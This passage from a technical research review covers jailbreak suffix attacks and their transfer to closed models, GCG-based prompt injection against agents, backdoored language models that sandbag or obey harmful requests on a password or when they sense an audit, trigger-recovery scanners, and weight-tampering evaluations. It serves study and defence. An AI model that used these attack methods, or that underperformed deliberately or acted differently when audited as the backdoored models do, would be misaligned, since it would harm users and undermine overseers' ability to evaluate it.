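| Qwen 2.5, then Llama 3.2 | −0.12 (not significant) | −0.12 (not significant) | 0.63 (not significant) |

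The push had the largest coefficient in most rows, multiplying the odds of transfer by 2.4 on Llama 3.2 and by almost 12 on Qwen. Similarity in meaning between two requests only weakly predicted whether a suffix would transfer from one to the other. Only the last two rows concern transfer between models, and there the pattern held only from Llama 3.2 to Qwen. Suffixes made on Qwen rarely worked on Llama 3.2, which left too few successes to analyse.

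The coefficients are less stable than the significance tests suggest. In Vicuna, the push had almost no effect when it was the only predictor (−0.05). The 800,000 cases for Qwen come from only 10,000 suffixes and 80 requests, so they are far from independent.

Ball and colleagues therefore changed the quantities deliberately. Adding a reward for the push to GCG's loss raised the average success rate on Llama 3.2 from 1.4% to 2.1% (from 552 to 855 successes in 40,000 combinations of suffix and request). Adding a reward for the shift in other directions raised it from 1.5% to 2.7% in a smaller test. In both cases, too large a reward made the attack worse than plain GCG. Rephrasing requests so that they activated refusal less also helped, but the correlations were weak (−0.08 on Qwen and −0.18 on Llama 3.2).

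These tests suggest that the push plays a causal role, but the gains are much smaller than those from IRIS, and the team picked the best of six reward strengths. The tests measured transfer between requests on one model, so they are only indirect evidence about closed models. The gap with IRIS may be due to the surrogate or to IRIS using every layer.

### Attention at the closing template tokens

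In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) give a different account of why some suffixes work on many requests. They generated 1,200 GCG suffixes on Gemma 2 2B, each for a single request, and tested them on 741 requests. Most worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on 20 to 60%.

Blocking attention from the suffix to the closing template tokens made almost every successful attack fail. The attacks usually failed even when the team had already written an agreeing opening into the reply, so the suffix does more than produce that opening. In the reverse experiment, copying the attention outputs at the closing tokens from successful attacks into failed ones made most of the failed attacks work.

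To measure how much of the attention output at the last closing token comes from the suffix, they compare the suffix's contribution $Y_s$ with the total $Y$:

$$D = \frac{Y_s \cdot Y}{\lVert Y \rVert^2}$$

If the suffix contributes $(3, 1)$ and the request contributes $(1, -1)$, the total is $(4, 0)$ and the suffix's share is $12/16 = 0.75$. Suffixes with a larger share tended to work on more requests, with a rank correlation of 0.55 at one later layer. The correlation also appeared in attempts that ended in refusal, so it isn't just a by-product of success.

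Rewarding attention to the suffix during the search raised the average share of requests on which a suffix worked from 11% to 21% on Gemma, from 2% to 9% on Llama 3.1, and from 35% to 39% on Qwen 2.5. Weakening the strongest 1% of attention links from the user's message to the closing tokens cut GCG's success rate from 60% to between 9% and 24% on the three models, and slightly reduced general performance.

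The attention and refusal accounts are compatible because they describe different stages of the same computation. Attention carries information from the request to the closing tokens, where researchers usually measure refusal. If the suffix supplies most of that information, less information about the request's harmfulness reaches those tokens, and the projection on the refusal direction should fall. Arditi and colleagues saw both changes with the single suffix they studied on Qwen 1.8B.

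The accounts could differ on which suffixes work best. A suffix can dominate attention by adding a large vector at right angles to the refusal direction, which would leave the projection onto that direction unchanged. Measuring attention and push on the same suffixes would show whether attention still predicts success once the push is known. Ben-Tov and colleagues leave the link to refusal directions for future work. They also studied transfer between requests within a model, so their results don't show that a suffix that captures attention in one model will do so in another.

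### Suffixes on later closed models

IRIS was tested on models released up to early 2025. More recent tests suggest that plain suffixes transfer poorly to later closed models. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that GCG succeeded in 98% of single attempts on GPT-3.5, 13% on GPT-4o and 1% on Claude Sonnet 4. An improved suffix search, *TAO-Attack*, reached an 82% success rate on GPT-3.5 Turbo with a suffix made on Vicuna 7B, but its rates on GPT-4 Turbo and two Gemini models remained low.

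The most informative test on newer models concerns a different failure, prompt injection. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) used GCG to hide instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email, and checked whether the agent carried them out. They created the text using Qwen3-4B and tested it on other models, keeping only tasks on which it had worked at least once on Qwen3-4B.

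| Model | Text made for one task | Text shared across tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | below 2% | below 2% |

The text still worked on a Qwen model almost 60 times larger but hardly at all on most models from other companies, so model family mattered more than size. A method that uses another language model to rewrite the text, and relies only on the target's behaviour, succeeded in about 5% of attempts on GPT-5. That rate is low, but in this test, text access to the target was more useful than full access to a surrogate.

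Some 2026 results are more favourable to transfer. *SlotGCG* (2026), which also optimises where to insert the tokens, reports strong transfer from Vicuna 7B to GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. *SALSA* (2026) trains a generator on suffixes from three open models and argues that these suffixes reflect a structure common to many models. The choice of surrogate also matters. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026), which evolves readable conversations instead of suffixes, found that attacks can transfer well from one model to another but poorly in reverse, and favours larger open models as surrogates.

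Transfer can also look much better than it is if the judge counts any non-refusal as a success. In *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026), attacks evolved on one generation of Gemma and replayed on another produced harmful answers 1.4 to 7.9% of the time. The same attacks avoided refusal in 44 to 52% of attempts on Gemma 1 and Gemma 3, and in 14 to 18% on Gemma 4.

The GCG tests on GPT-5 and Claude used an output objective, so they don't show how well a suffix optimised with a refusal term would work on those models. IRIS's gain on GPT-4o suggests some improvement, but this is uncertain because the refusal suffixes made with ActGCG, the method that imitates an activation edit, usually failed even on related open models.

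### The model and the service around it

A closed model usually sits behind other safeguards, such as a hidden system prompt and filters that check the input or the reply. A suffix that suppresses refusal in a surrogate has no particular reason to affect a separate filter. The success rate against a service is therefore a product:

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{passes filters}) \times P(\text{harmful answer} \mid \text{passes filters})$$

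Only the success rate among prompts that pass the service's filter measures transfer to the model itself. Huang and colleagues could separate the filter's rejections from the model's refusals on o1-mini because the service returned an error when its filter rejected a prompt. Of 2,500 attempts with IRIS suffixes, the filter stopped 1,023, the model refused 939, and 538 succeeded. The success rate was 22% across all attempts and 36% among the prompts that reached the model. The 36% may differ from the rate for the model without a filter, because the prompts that the filter stopped may have been easier or harder for the model to refuse.

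Many services don't reveal which safeguard stopped an attack. The 1% success rate on Claude Sonnet 4, for example, could mean that the model resists transferred suffixes, that a filter catches them, or both. A user is equally safe in each case, but a developer who removes or replaces the filter needs to know whether the model resists the suffixes without it.

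## Recovering planted backdoor triggers

Coverage is easier to measure for planted backdoors than for refusal, because researchers know at least one trigger that a search should find. They train a model to behave normally unless the trigger appears in its input, then give the model to someone who has to find the trigger. They can count the misses, and can count false alarms by also testing models with no backdoor.

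The problem is also practical, because a company that downloads an open model can't tell from the model's ordinary behaviour whether someone has tampered with its training. More training may not help. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which several kinds of safety training failed to remove planted backdoors.

### From image patches to text

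An early approach, trigger inversion, works backwards from the output. In *Neural Cleanse* (2019), Wang and colleagues searched, for each class $y$ of an image classifier $f$, for the smallest patch that moves every image into that class:

$$\min_{m,\,\Delta}\; \sum_x \ell\big(f((1-m)\,x + m\,\Delta),\; y\big) + \lambda \lVert m \rVert_1$$

Here $\ell$ is the classification loss, $\Delta$ is the patch's pattern, the mask $m$ sets where the patch covers the image, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty on the patch's size. Suppose a classifier has ten classes, and nine of them need a patch of at least 60 pixels while the tenth needs only 9. Someone has probably trained the model to predict the tenth class when an image contains a small patch.

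In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), Casper and colleagues planted 12 triggers of three kinds in an image classifier and measured whether each of a range of tools helped people identify them. Sixteen of the tools highlight the parts of an image that influenced the classifier's decision. These often failed even when given images containing the trigger, which a real tester wouldn't have. They also tested seven tools that don't need such images because they synthesise their own from the model alone, as feature visualisation does.

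Trigger inversion is much harder for language models than for classifiers. A defender can test each of a classifier's few classes as the backdoor's target, but a language model's target output could be any text. There are also far too many possible triggers to search exhaustively. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that vocabularies often exceed 32,000 tokens, which allows more than $3 \times 10^{22}$ five-token triggers.

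### ContextBench's ten backdoored models

Graham and colleagues included ten backdoored language models in ContextBench, their benchmark of methods that search for text. Three are versions of Gemma 2 2B that sandbag, or deliberately underperform, by giving wrong answers to science questions when a password of one, two or three tokens appears. A fourth does the same when a system log suggests that someone is auditing it. The fifth writes a hostile message when its input contains news headlines from mid-2023 or later, and the other five comply with harmful requests after a password of 5 to 11 tokens.

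The tester knows the hidden behaviour but not the trigger, so Graham and colleagues used output objectives, such as raising the probability of wrong answers. They ran both GCG and EPO, a variant of GCG that also rewards fluent text.

| Trigger | EPO | GCG |
|---|---|---|
| One-token password | 5.1% | 2.5% |
| Two-token password | 0% | 0% |
| Three-token password | 0% | 0% |
| Signs of an audit | 0% | 0% |
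| Recent headlines (score out of 10) | 1.1 | 0.0 |

EPO's lead on the one-token password is weak evidence that it works better than GCG. The team scored about 50 texts per method, so the percentages amount to two or three successes for EPO and one for GCG. EPO also failed to recover multi-token passwords from the models that comply with harmful requests.

The audit trigger's score of zero may be partly due to the scoring method. GPT-4o was given three real triggers and one text from the search and had to pick the odd one out. It picked the search text every time. A text could resemble the triggers in some ways and still fail this test, and Graham and colleagues acknowledge that the test may be too strict. The headline score came from a judge instructed to be generous.

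### Why a longer trigger gives the search no signal

GCG and EPO change one token at a time and keep changes that improve the score. This works only if part of the trigger produces part of the effect. Suppose a backdoor requires every token of an $n$-token password, and let $m_i$ be 1 if token $i$ is in place and 0 if it isn't. In an idealised model, the strength of the hidden behaviour is the product of these values, and its derivative with respect to one of them is the product of the others:

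$$s = m_1 m_2 \cdots m_n, \qquad \frac{\partial s}{\partial m_i} = \prod_{j \neq i} m_j$$

If two or more tokens are missing, every derivative is zero. If the password is "silver kettle" and the search starts from unrelated text, inserting either word alone changes nothing, so the gradient favours neither word and the forward-pass test gives no reason to keep one. The search has to find both words at once by chance. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, there are 900 million possible pairs, even if the password's position is known.

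This explains the zeros for longer passwords but not the low score for the one-token password, where the derivative is always 1. Errors in the gradient's linear estimate are a more likely cause of that low score. The search can also get stuck on other text that makes wrong answers more likely.

Unlike the idealised backdoor, many backdoors respond to only part of their trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues took a five-token trigger that makes models repeat a hostile sentence and tested random subsets of its tokens. In Gemma 3 270M, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time. Llama 3.1 8B responded at high rates to three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini was less sensitive to partial triggers. In the first two models, partial matches would therefore give a token-by-token search some guidance. They found no clear link between sensitivity to partial triggers and model size or fine-tuning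 method, and they expect that an attacker could use extra training to make a backdoor respond only to its exact trigger.

### Reaching the behaviour without the trigger

Some of the text that EPO found in ContextBench produced the hidden behaviour without containing the trigger. One example contained a different question before the real one, so the model answered the wrong question. Another contained an instruction to list the alphabet. An unrelated sentence about Japanese women also caused wrong answers, for no apparent reason. Neither method recovered the longer passwords, but the optimised text still lowered the models' accuracy somewhat, though less than the real passwords did.

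The first two cases would probably confuse a clean model as well, so they reveal little about the backdoor. Testers could run the same text on a clean copy of the model, if they have one, to help distinguish an ordinary adversarial input from one that uses the backdoor. Text that uses the backdoor is enough to show that someone has tampered with the model. But a tester who wants to predict when the behaviour will occur, or filter out the inputs that cause it, needs to know the trigger.

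But the known trigger may not be the only one. The headline model had learned to respond normally to headlines from 2017 to 2019 and with hostility to those from July 2023. EPO's text for this model mentioned the war in Ukraine and the Omicron variant of COVID-19, and a single token was sometimes enough to produce the hostile message. Omicron dates from 2021 and was absent from the training headlines, so the model may have learned a broader rule than its trainers intended, such as responding with hostility to any news after 2019. A judge who compares the text with the intended trigger would undercount such findings.

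*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that backdoored language models produced harmful answers in response to words other than the planted trigger. When the trigger was present, the activations for harmful requests moved close to those for harmless ones. If this shift is how a backdoor disables refusal, a search for text that causes the same shift might find a substitute for the trigger without revealing the planted one.

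Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, looked for alternative triggers systematically in image classifiers. They computed a backdoor direction $d$ in the same way as the refusal direction, by subtracting the mean activation on clean images from the mean on the same images with the trigger. For the activation $\varphi(x)$ of an image $x$ and the backdoor's target class $y_t$, their attack maximises

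$$J(x) = \log p(y_t \mid x) + \beta\,\big(\varphi(x) \cdot d\big)$$

The first term is an output objective and the second is an internal one. With small changes to the pixels, the attack often reached the target class without the original trigger, and it also worked after defences had suppressed that trigger. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, one defence cut the original trigger's success rate to 8–21%, but alternative triggers still succeeded on 74–87% of images. After another defence, the rates were 7–10% for the original trigger and 63–85% for the alternatives.

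The internal term didn't make the attack more successful, though. Abad and colleagues also report results for an ordinary attack that uses only the output objective. With the same limit on pixel changes, it beat the guided attack in 11 of 12 settings on ResNet-18 and tied in the other. On TinyImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes, it succeeded on 93.2% of images for a patch trigger, compared with 89.5% for the guided attack. For images, the output objective already gives a useful gradient, unlike in the search for a multi-token password.

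Abad and colleagues argue that the internal term is valuable because it ensures an alternative trigger uses the backdoor instead of some other weakness. This is only partly convincing. They found that moving activations along $d$ raises the target class's score, so any attack aimed at that class is likely to move them somewhat along $d$. Small pixel changes can also make clean classifiers predict a chosen class. Running the same attack on a clean classifier would show how much of the attack's success depends on the backdoor.

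### Searching with an internal target

In ContextBench, Graham and colleagues trained a linear probe to detect the audit trigger, then used EPO to search for text that moved activations along the probe's direction. This text was much closer to the intended trigger than text found by optimising for an output, and it caused wrong answers nearly every time.

This is good evidence that EPO can find suitable text when given the right direction. It isn't a fair comparison of internal and output objectives, because the probe was trained on examples of the trigger, while the output objective used only the hidden behaviour. A tester with those examples would already know roughly what the trigger was. The result would be more useful if a tester could find the direction another way, for instance from a related model with a known backdoor.

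ContextBench also tests how well each method follows a given direction, using 205 sparse autoencoder latents from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. The latents respond to anything from a single word to a language or a mood. The published comparison covers the 102 from Gemma. Graham and colleagues divided each activation by the highest one in a sample of ordinary text, so a value of 1 matches the strongest natural example. They also excluded text that was too repetitive or too strange.

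| Source of text | Average activation | Latents on which it beat GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.45 | – |
| Strongly activating ordinary text | 0.85 | 81% |
| GCG | 2.11 | 82% |
| EPO | 3.11 | 97% |
| EPO with GPT-4o suggesting rewrites | 3.56 | 99% |
| EPO with a second model filling gaps | 3.79 | 99% |

EPO found text that activated a typical latent far more than ordinary text did, and its two extensions improved the average further. The extensions' advantage is uncertain for individual latents. The better extension beat plain EPO on 60% of latents, with a confidence interval of about 50% to 70%. All the EPO methods gained most on latents that respond to a varied vocabulary.

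The filter for strange text was loose. It accepted text with a cross-entropy (average surprise per token) of up to 9. Assuming the usual units, nats, this is a perplexity of about 8,100, well above the 3,596 of the nonsensical prompt that EPO found for a neuron in Pythia-12B. Some of the high activations may therefore come from text that no user would write.

The results also depend on which score is optimised. The table uses the highest activation at any token. When Graham and colleagues instead optimised the average activation over the whole text, GCG beat EPO on 68% of latents, and the better extension only tied with the examples from ordinary text.

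GPT-4o had information that EPO didn't, including a description of each latent and examples of text that activated it. The description sometimes misled GPT-4o. For example, one latent responded mostly to the number 1, which its description didn't make clear. EPO beat prompting with GPT-4o, but that model dates from 2024, and current models are much more capable. They might write better text from the same examples or notice when a description doesn't fit, so the gap may be smaller today.

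ContextBench's third task is to rewrite one sentence in each of 500 short stories so that a model predicts a chosen word later in the story. GPT-4o beat EPO on 87.5% of stories and beat EPO with rewrites on 83.3%, although it had the advantage of seeing the chosen word. In eight of 20 sampled stories, EPO had simply inserted that word into the sentence. Access to a model's internals therefore helped most when the target was an unfamiliar latent and least when ordinary language skill was enough.

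### Where the trigger signal travels in Gaperon

Three 2026 studies suggest that a tester who knows the hidden behaviour but has no examples of its trigger could fail to find the trigger by searching along the direction for that behaviour. The studies examined Gaperon, a family of English and French language models whose developers planted harmless backdoors during pre-training. One trigger is a three-word Latin phrase, nine tokens long, that makes the model continue English text in French. Another phrase switches it to German.

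*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) traces the French trigger through the 32 layers of the 8-billion-parameter model. Attention heads in the early layers combine information from the trigger's tokens at the last token position. The signal then passes through the middle layers, and the last layer's MLP does most of the conversion into a preference for French words. Corrupting the activation at the last position, in any layer, almost completely eliminated the switch to French.

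The team also trained probes to tell ordinary French text from English. In the later middle layers, these probes mostly classified text with the trigger as English, even though the corruption tests showed that the trigger's signal was present in those layers. A search for text that raises a French probe's output there would therefore probably find French text instead of the Latin phrase.

Kulumba and colleagues describe the trigger's signal as orthogonal to the natural French direction. They caution that the French direction is poorly defined in many of the layers concerned, because different pairs of French and English sentences give different directions. Their evidence therefore supports the narrower claim that French probes do not detect the signal.

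The same study tested reordered versions of the trigger. The original three-word phrase succeeded 98.9% of the time. Reversing the words lowered the rate to 69.8%, but the other four orders each succeeded at least 96% of the time. Shuffling the nine tokens across the words left only 12% of prompts favouring French. A token-by-token search might therefore have to assemble whole words before the model responded, although it wouldn't need to put them in the right order.

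An earlier Gaperon study seems to suggest the opposite. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) identified the ten attention heads that contribute most to the trigger's effect and the ten that contribute most to choosing a language in ordinary text. The two lists shared three to six heads, depending on the model and language, far more than expected by chance. The team concluded that the trigger reuses the model's existing language circuits.

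The two findings may be compatible. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the shared heads that stood out for French were in layers 27 and 30, after most of the layers where the probes failed to detect the trigger. The trigger's signal could stay separate at first and join the model's ordinary language processing near the end. If so, a tester who knows only the behaviour might do better with a direction from a late layer, but that direction would also respond to ordinary French.

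Sparse autoencoder latents don't require the tester to choose a concept in advance, but latents that detect a trigger don't always control the model's response to it. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on Gaperon's activations and found latents that separated text with the trigger from other text almost perfectly. At layer 15, they found perfect detectors in the attention output, the MLP output and the running sum of activations. They then tested whether each kind of latent controlled the switch to French. When they added a latent to the running sum, up to 89% of trigger-free prompts continued in French, compared with only about 2% for attention and MLP latents.

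The two effects differ more clearly for the German trigger. At the same layer, removing selected latents from the running sum lowered the rate of German continuations by 92 percentage points, but adding a latent never produced German. The team suggests that the model's German is too limited for one direction to produce it. A search could therefore maximise a latent that detects the trigger without producing the behaviour.

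All of those autoencoders were trained on text containing the trigger. To approximate an audit by someone who doesn't know the trigger, Antoun and colleagues trained others on text without it. Some of their latents could still switch the model's output to French or German more than 90% of the time. But when the team replaced the model's activations with these autoencoders' reconstructions, the French trigger worked only 16% of the time and the German one never did. The autoencoders had latents that could change the language, but their reconstructions lost the information that connects the trigger to the change. Even this test wasn't fully blind, because the team used prompts containing the trigger to choose which latents to examine. None of the three studies tried to recover a trigger by searching for text.

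### Looking for a trigger without examples of it

In a 2025 progress report, Qin, Hua and colleagues described a different approach. They assumed that the tester knows the hidden response and that the trigger is a concept, such as fruit, instead of an arbitrary string. In their simplest method, they run the model on harmless prompts, take the gradient of the hidden response's loss with respect to the activations, and rank sparse autoencoder latents by how closely they align with this gradient. As in TCAV, this alignment measures how sensitive the output is to each concept, so the method produces a list of likely concepts instead of text.

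The team trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B to give a fixed refusal when a prompt mentioned fruit, or both fruit and snow sports, or astrology in prophetic language. One author recovered the astrology trigger knowing only the response. For the trigger that needed two concepts, the simplest method at first found only snow. After the team switched to prompts about snow, it also found fruit. The product formula predicts this, because the gradient for one part of a trigger is largest when the other part is already present.

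The methods may have succeeded partly because most of the responses hinted at the trigger. The fruit model's response, for example, was that it didn't like fruit, although the method also worked with just the opening words of that refusal. The methods largely failed on two more realistic tasks. In one, a model had learned from invented articles that people with peanut allergies shouldn't eat bananas. The team knew about the banana warnings and tried to recover the link with peanuts. They found activation edits that produced the warnings, but couldn't interpret the edits as related to peanuts.

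Bullwinkel and colleagues, at Microsoft, assume less about what the tester knows. Their scanner needs no examples of the trigger and no description of the hidden behaviour, but it relies on the model having memorised some of the data used to plant the backdoor. The scanner first prompts the model with the template tokens that come just before a user's message and collects what it writes. Backdoored models often reproduce training examples in this way, including the trigger. The scanner then picks out frequently repeated strings, cuts them into candidates, and tests each candidate $x$ with a set of ordinary prompts $P$:

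$$L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|} \sum_{p \in P} \big(\gamma\, L_{\text{attention}} + \delta\, L_{\text{entropy}} + \zeta\, L_{\text{divergence}}\big)$$

The loss is low when a candidate has three effects that the team had observed with real triggers: the other tokens in the prompt attend little to it, the model's next words become more predictable, and the model's usual reply becomes unlikely. The first effect is measured inside the model and the other two in its output. Finally, the scanner checks whether any of the ten best candidates substantially changes the model's replies.

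Multi-token passwords are a problem for a token-by-token search, which has to build the trigger from parts that may have no effect alone. The scanner avoids this by testing whole strings that the model has already written. It needs no gradients, and it can succeed with only part of a trigger if that part is enough to activate the backdoor.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models that had learned to repeat a fixed hostile sentence, with no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also detected five of six models that had learned to write insecure code. For one of these five, the string it found didn't resemble the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code. An older scanner, which reconstructs the hidden response instead of the trigger, detected between 43% and 92% of the hostile-sentence models in the three families where it finished in time. The new scanner detected between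 67% and 100% of the hostile-sentence models in those families.

The 41 models differ in size, architecture and fine-tuning method, but they share a hidden response and mostly the same trigger. The 88% detection rate therefore shows that the scanner is reliable across models, not that it would find 88% of different backdoors. The final check also depends somewhat on knowing the behaviour. For the hostile models, it tests whether replies become similar to one another, and for the coding models, it runs a tool that detects insecure code. A backdoor that subtly changed a model's advice might need another check.

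Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, acknowledges that the scanner works best when a backdoor produces a fixed response and may miss some kinds of backdoor. It also needs the model's files, so outsiders can't use it on closed models.

The reliance on memorised data may be a more serious limit. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tried the scanner's approach on a backdoor of their own and found only weak evidence of memorisation. Many of their triggers depend on meaning instead of a fixed string, so there is no single string for the model to repeat. For example, one model quotes Voldemort when a user sounds obsessed with Harry Potter, but not when the user merely mentions the books.

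Their own method compares the suspect model with a reference model that they assume to be clean. They fine-tune the reference to reproduce the suspect's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, so the reference learns the suspect's normal processing but not its hidden behaviour. The tester then runs both models on a larger collection of prompts and adds up the differences across layers:

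$$s(x) = \sum_l \Big(1 - \cos\big(h_l^{\text{ref}}(x),\; h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x)\big)\Big)$$

A high score means the suspect is doing something the reference hasn't learned. Haselhorst and colleagues ranked 518 groups of prompts for each of eight models with planted backdoors. They measured how well the top ten groups matched those most relevant to the backdoor. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, the results ranged from 0.30 to 0.74, compared with 0.01 to 0.02 for random rankings. When they trained a model to evade detection by this method, its backdoor also became weaker.

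The rankings often provide a clue to the backdoor rather than the trigger. Prompts that contained the Harry Potter trigger scored 204 standard deviations above ordinary prompts, while near misses scored only 3.7 above. A real tester's collection is much more likely to contain near misses than the exact trigger, so detection would usually depend on the weaker signal. The measure of relevance also covers prompts related to the hidden behaviour, so a good ranking may reveal only what the backdoor does.

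The test was also a little easier than a real audit, because Haselhorst and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.7, which wrote the prompts, to include a few topics close to the triggers. They didn't tell it about any backdoor, and they reasoned that any large collection of prompts would contain such topics. This is reasonable for Harry Potter but less so for an arbitrary password, which has no related topics. Microsoft's scanner is better suited to passwords, if the model has memorised them.

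## Whether internal attacks reveal failures that prompt tests miss

When researchers plant a trigger in a model, they know what a search should find. They don't know this for an ordinary model, so if tests find no failures, the model may be safe, or the testers may have tried the wrong prompts, since they can try only a tiny fraction of all possible ones.

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, describe this as a problem of bounds. If $f(x)$ is the harm a model does in response to prompt $x$, the worst result in a test set $T$ can't exceed the worst result over all prompts:

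$$\max_{x \in T} f(x) \;\le\; \max_{x} f(x)$$

A prompt test therefore gives only a lower bound on the model's worst behaviour. Che and colleagues propose testing models as safety engineers test critical systems, under stresses at least as extreme as those they will meet in use. Engineers design buildings, for example, to hold several times their intended load. The equivalent for a language model is tampering, which means changing its weights or activations in ways that nobody can by typing into a chat window.

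If tampering with a model's internals can do everything a prompt can do and more, the worst possible tampering is at least as bad as the worst possible prompt. But testers only find the attacks their search turns up, so a tampering test gives only a lower bound on the harm tampering can do, and that bound may fall below what the worst prompt can do. Suppose the worst possible prompt would get harmful answers to 40% of requests, and prompt tests have reached 10%. A tampering test that reaches 70% would safely overestimate what prompts can do, but one that reaches 30% would underestimate it, even though 30% is three times what the prompt tests found. Only experiments can show which case is typical.

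### Suppressed biology knowledge

Che and colleagues studied unlearning, training that aims to remove particular knowledge from a model. They used eight unlearning methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct to suppress biology knowledge that could help someone make a weapon, and saved eight versions of the model from each run. They also included a published model from another team, for a total of 65 models.

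They tried 11 attacks on every model. Five were prompt attacks, including GCG and a handwritten prefix. The other six were kinds of tampering: optimised changes to token embeddings, optimised changes to the activations of an early layer, pruning (deleting the least important weights), fine-tuning on unrelated text, and two forms of fine-tuning on biology papers. They measured success by the rise in the model's score on a multiple-choice biology test, where guessing gives about 25%. These are the scores for the best version from each method:

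| Unlearning method | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Gradient Difference | 25% | 27% | 67% |
| Random Misdirection (RMU) | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 32% | 39% | 64% |
| Representation Noising | 29% | 30% | 65% |
| Erasure of Language Memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Representation Rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
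| Tamper Attack Resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |
| PullBack & proJect | 31% | 32% | 64% |

The best prompt attacks raised scores by 1 to 14 points, while the best tampering attacks raised them by 8 to 47. Someone who tested the Representation Rerouting model with prompts alone would conclude that the knowledge was gone. Tamper Attack Resistance was the only method that withstood tampering, but the model it produced could barely write fluently.

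Fine-tuning probably uncovered biology the models still knew, rather than teaching it to them again. A single training step on 64 harmless biology texts raised the score by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods, and so little training can't have taught the models that much. The prompt attacks had mostly failed to reach this knowledge.

The better of the two biology fine-tuning attacks matched or beat the best of the five prompt attacks on 64 of the 65 models. For a stricter check, the UK AI Security Institute contributed a prompt attack whose details it kept from the rest of the team. Fine-tuning matched or beat that attack on 60 models. This is good evidence that fine-tuning usually gives a pessimistic estimate of what prompts can do, but one new attack produced five exceptions, so it isn't guaranteed to.

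The estimate is also very loose. Fine-tuning restored most of the lost score for seven of the eight methods, whether or not prompts could restore any of it. Representation Rerouting and RMU with latent adversarial training scored almost the same under tampering (66% and 64%), but the best prompt attack reached 28% on one and 39% on the other.

Later work on refusal found even less variation. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried nine tampering attacks on 21 open models and counted only attacks that lowered a model's score on a general knowledge test by at most a tenth. On every model, at least one attack raised the average harmfulness of replies above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1. For models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and no special defences, the worst scores all lay between 0.86 and 0.90. These results are a strong warning to anyone who releases a model's weights,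 but they can't show which models resist prompts better, because every model failed about equally badly. The only attack that left the weights unchanged, an optimised change to the embeddings, was comparatively mild on the models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

### Predicting prompt attacks from tampering

Tampering would be more useful to someone testing a closed service if the results predicted which prompt attacks will work. Che and colleagues first looked for a common pattern by tabulating the results by model and attack, giving more weight to models with better unlearning. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds a few underlying quantities that account for most of the variation. Three components explained 89% of it. If the 11 attacks had been unrelated and equally variable, three components would have explained about 27%.

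The team concludes that different attacks exploit related mechanisms. That is plausible, but the 89% is weaker evidence than it seems. Almost all the models come from eight training runs, so many rows of the table are near copies. The team also doesn't mention putting the attacks on a common scale, so the fine-tuning attacks, which had by far the largest effects, probably account for much of the explained variation.

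The prompt attacks correlated strongly with one another, at 0.78 to 0.97, so a tester who has run one learns fairly little from another. The correlations between tampering and prompt attacks were lower and more varied. A low correlation could mean that tampering provides information that prompt attacks don't, or that it measures something irrelevant to prompts.

The team used the success of a few attacks on each model to predict the success of the best prompt attack. They fitted a linear regression to all the models except those made with one unlearning method, then tested it on those. The best combination of four prompt attacks gave a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual success. When the combination could also include tampering attacks, the correlation rose to 0.83, which raised the share of variation explained from about 59% to 69%.

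Some of this gain was inevitable. The 0.83 comes from the best of all possible combinations, including those made up only of prompt attacks, so it couldn't have been lower than 0.77. With more combinations to choose from, one is also more likely to do well by chance. Che and colleagues argue that the experiment understates the value of tampering, because its strongest prompt attacks, GCG and AutoPrompt, are similar and predict each other unusually well, while a really new attack might resemble neither. Both points are reasonable, and the experiment doesn't show which matters more. Tampering results didn't improve predictions of how well prompt attacks work on average, so any benefit is limited to predicting the worst case.

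Optimised changes to embeddings and activations are the kinds of tampering closest to this subject, and their success correlated with that of the public prompt attacks. Correlations with the Institute's secret attack were weaker, and only those for pruning and fine-tuning on unrelated text remained clear. When the team replaced the biology test with another from the Institute, most kinds of tampering again predicted little. Tampering may therefore help predict the success of new attacks on the same task, but be less useful for predicting results on other tasks.

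None of the 11 attacks in the study by Che and colleagues follows a concept direction. Even the embedding and activation attacks optimise for a chosen output. Their results support the general idea of testing a model from the inside, but are only indirect evidence about searches along a refusal direction.

The evidence on refusal is more limited. The team ran a parallel experiment on nine versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, eight of which other groups had trained to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning again beat the best of the five prompt attacks on all but one model, the version trained to comply with everything. Success under tampering did not clearly correlate with success under the prompt attacks, though this may only reflect the small number of models. It did correlate with success under Cascade, a commercial attack that spreads a request over several turns of conversation. Cascade also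 tended to do at least as well as the tampering attacks, so in this experiment tampering was not reliably stronger than a good prompt attack.

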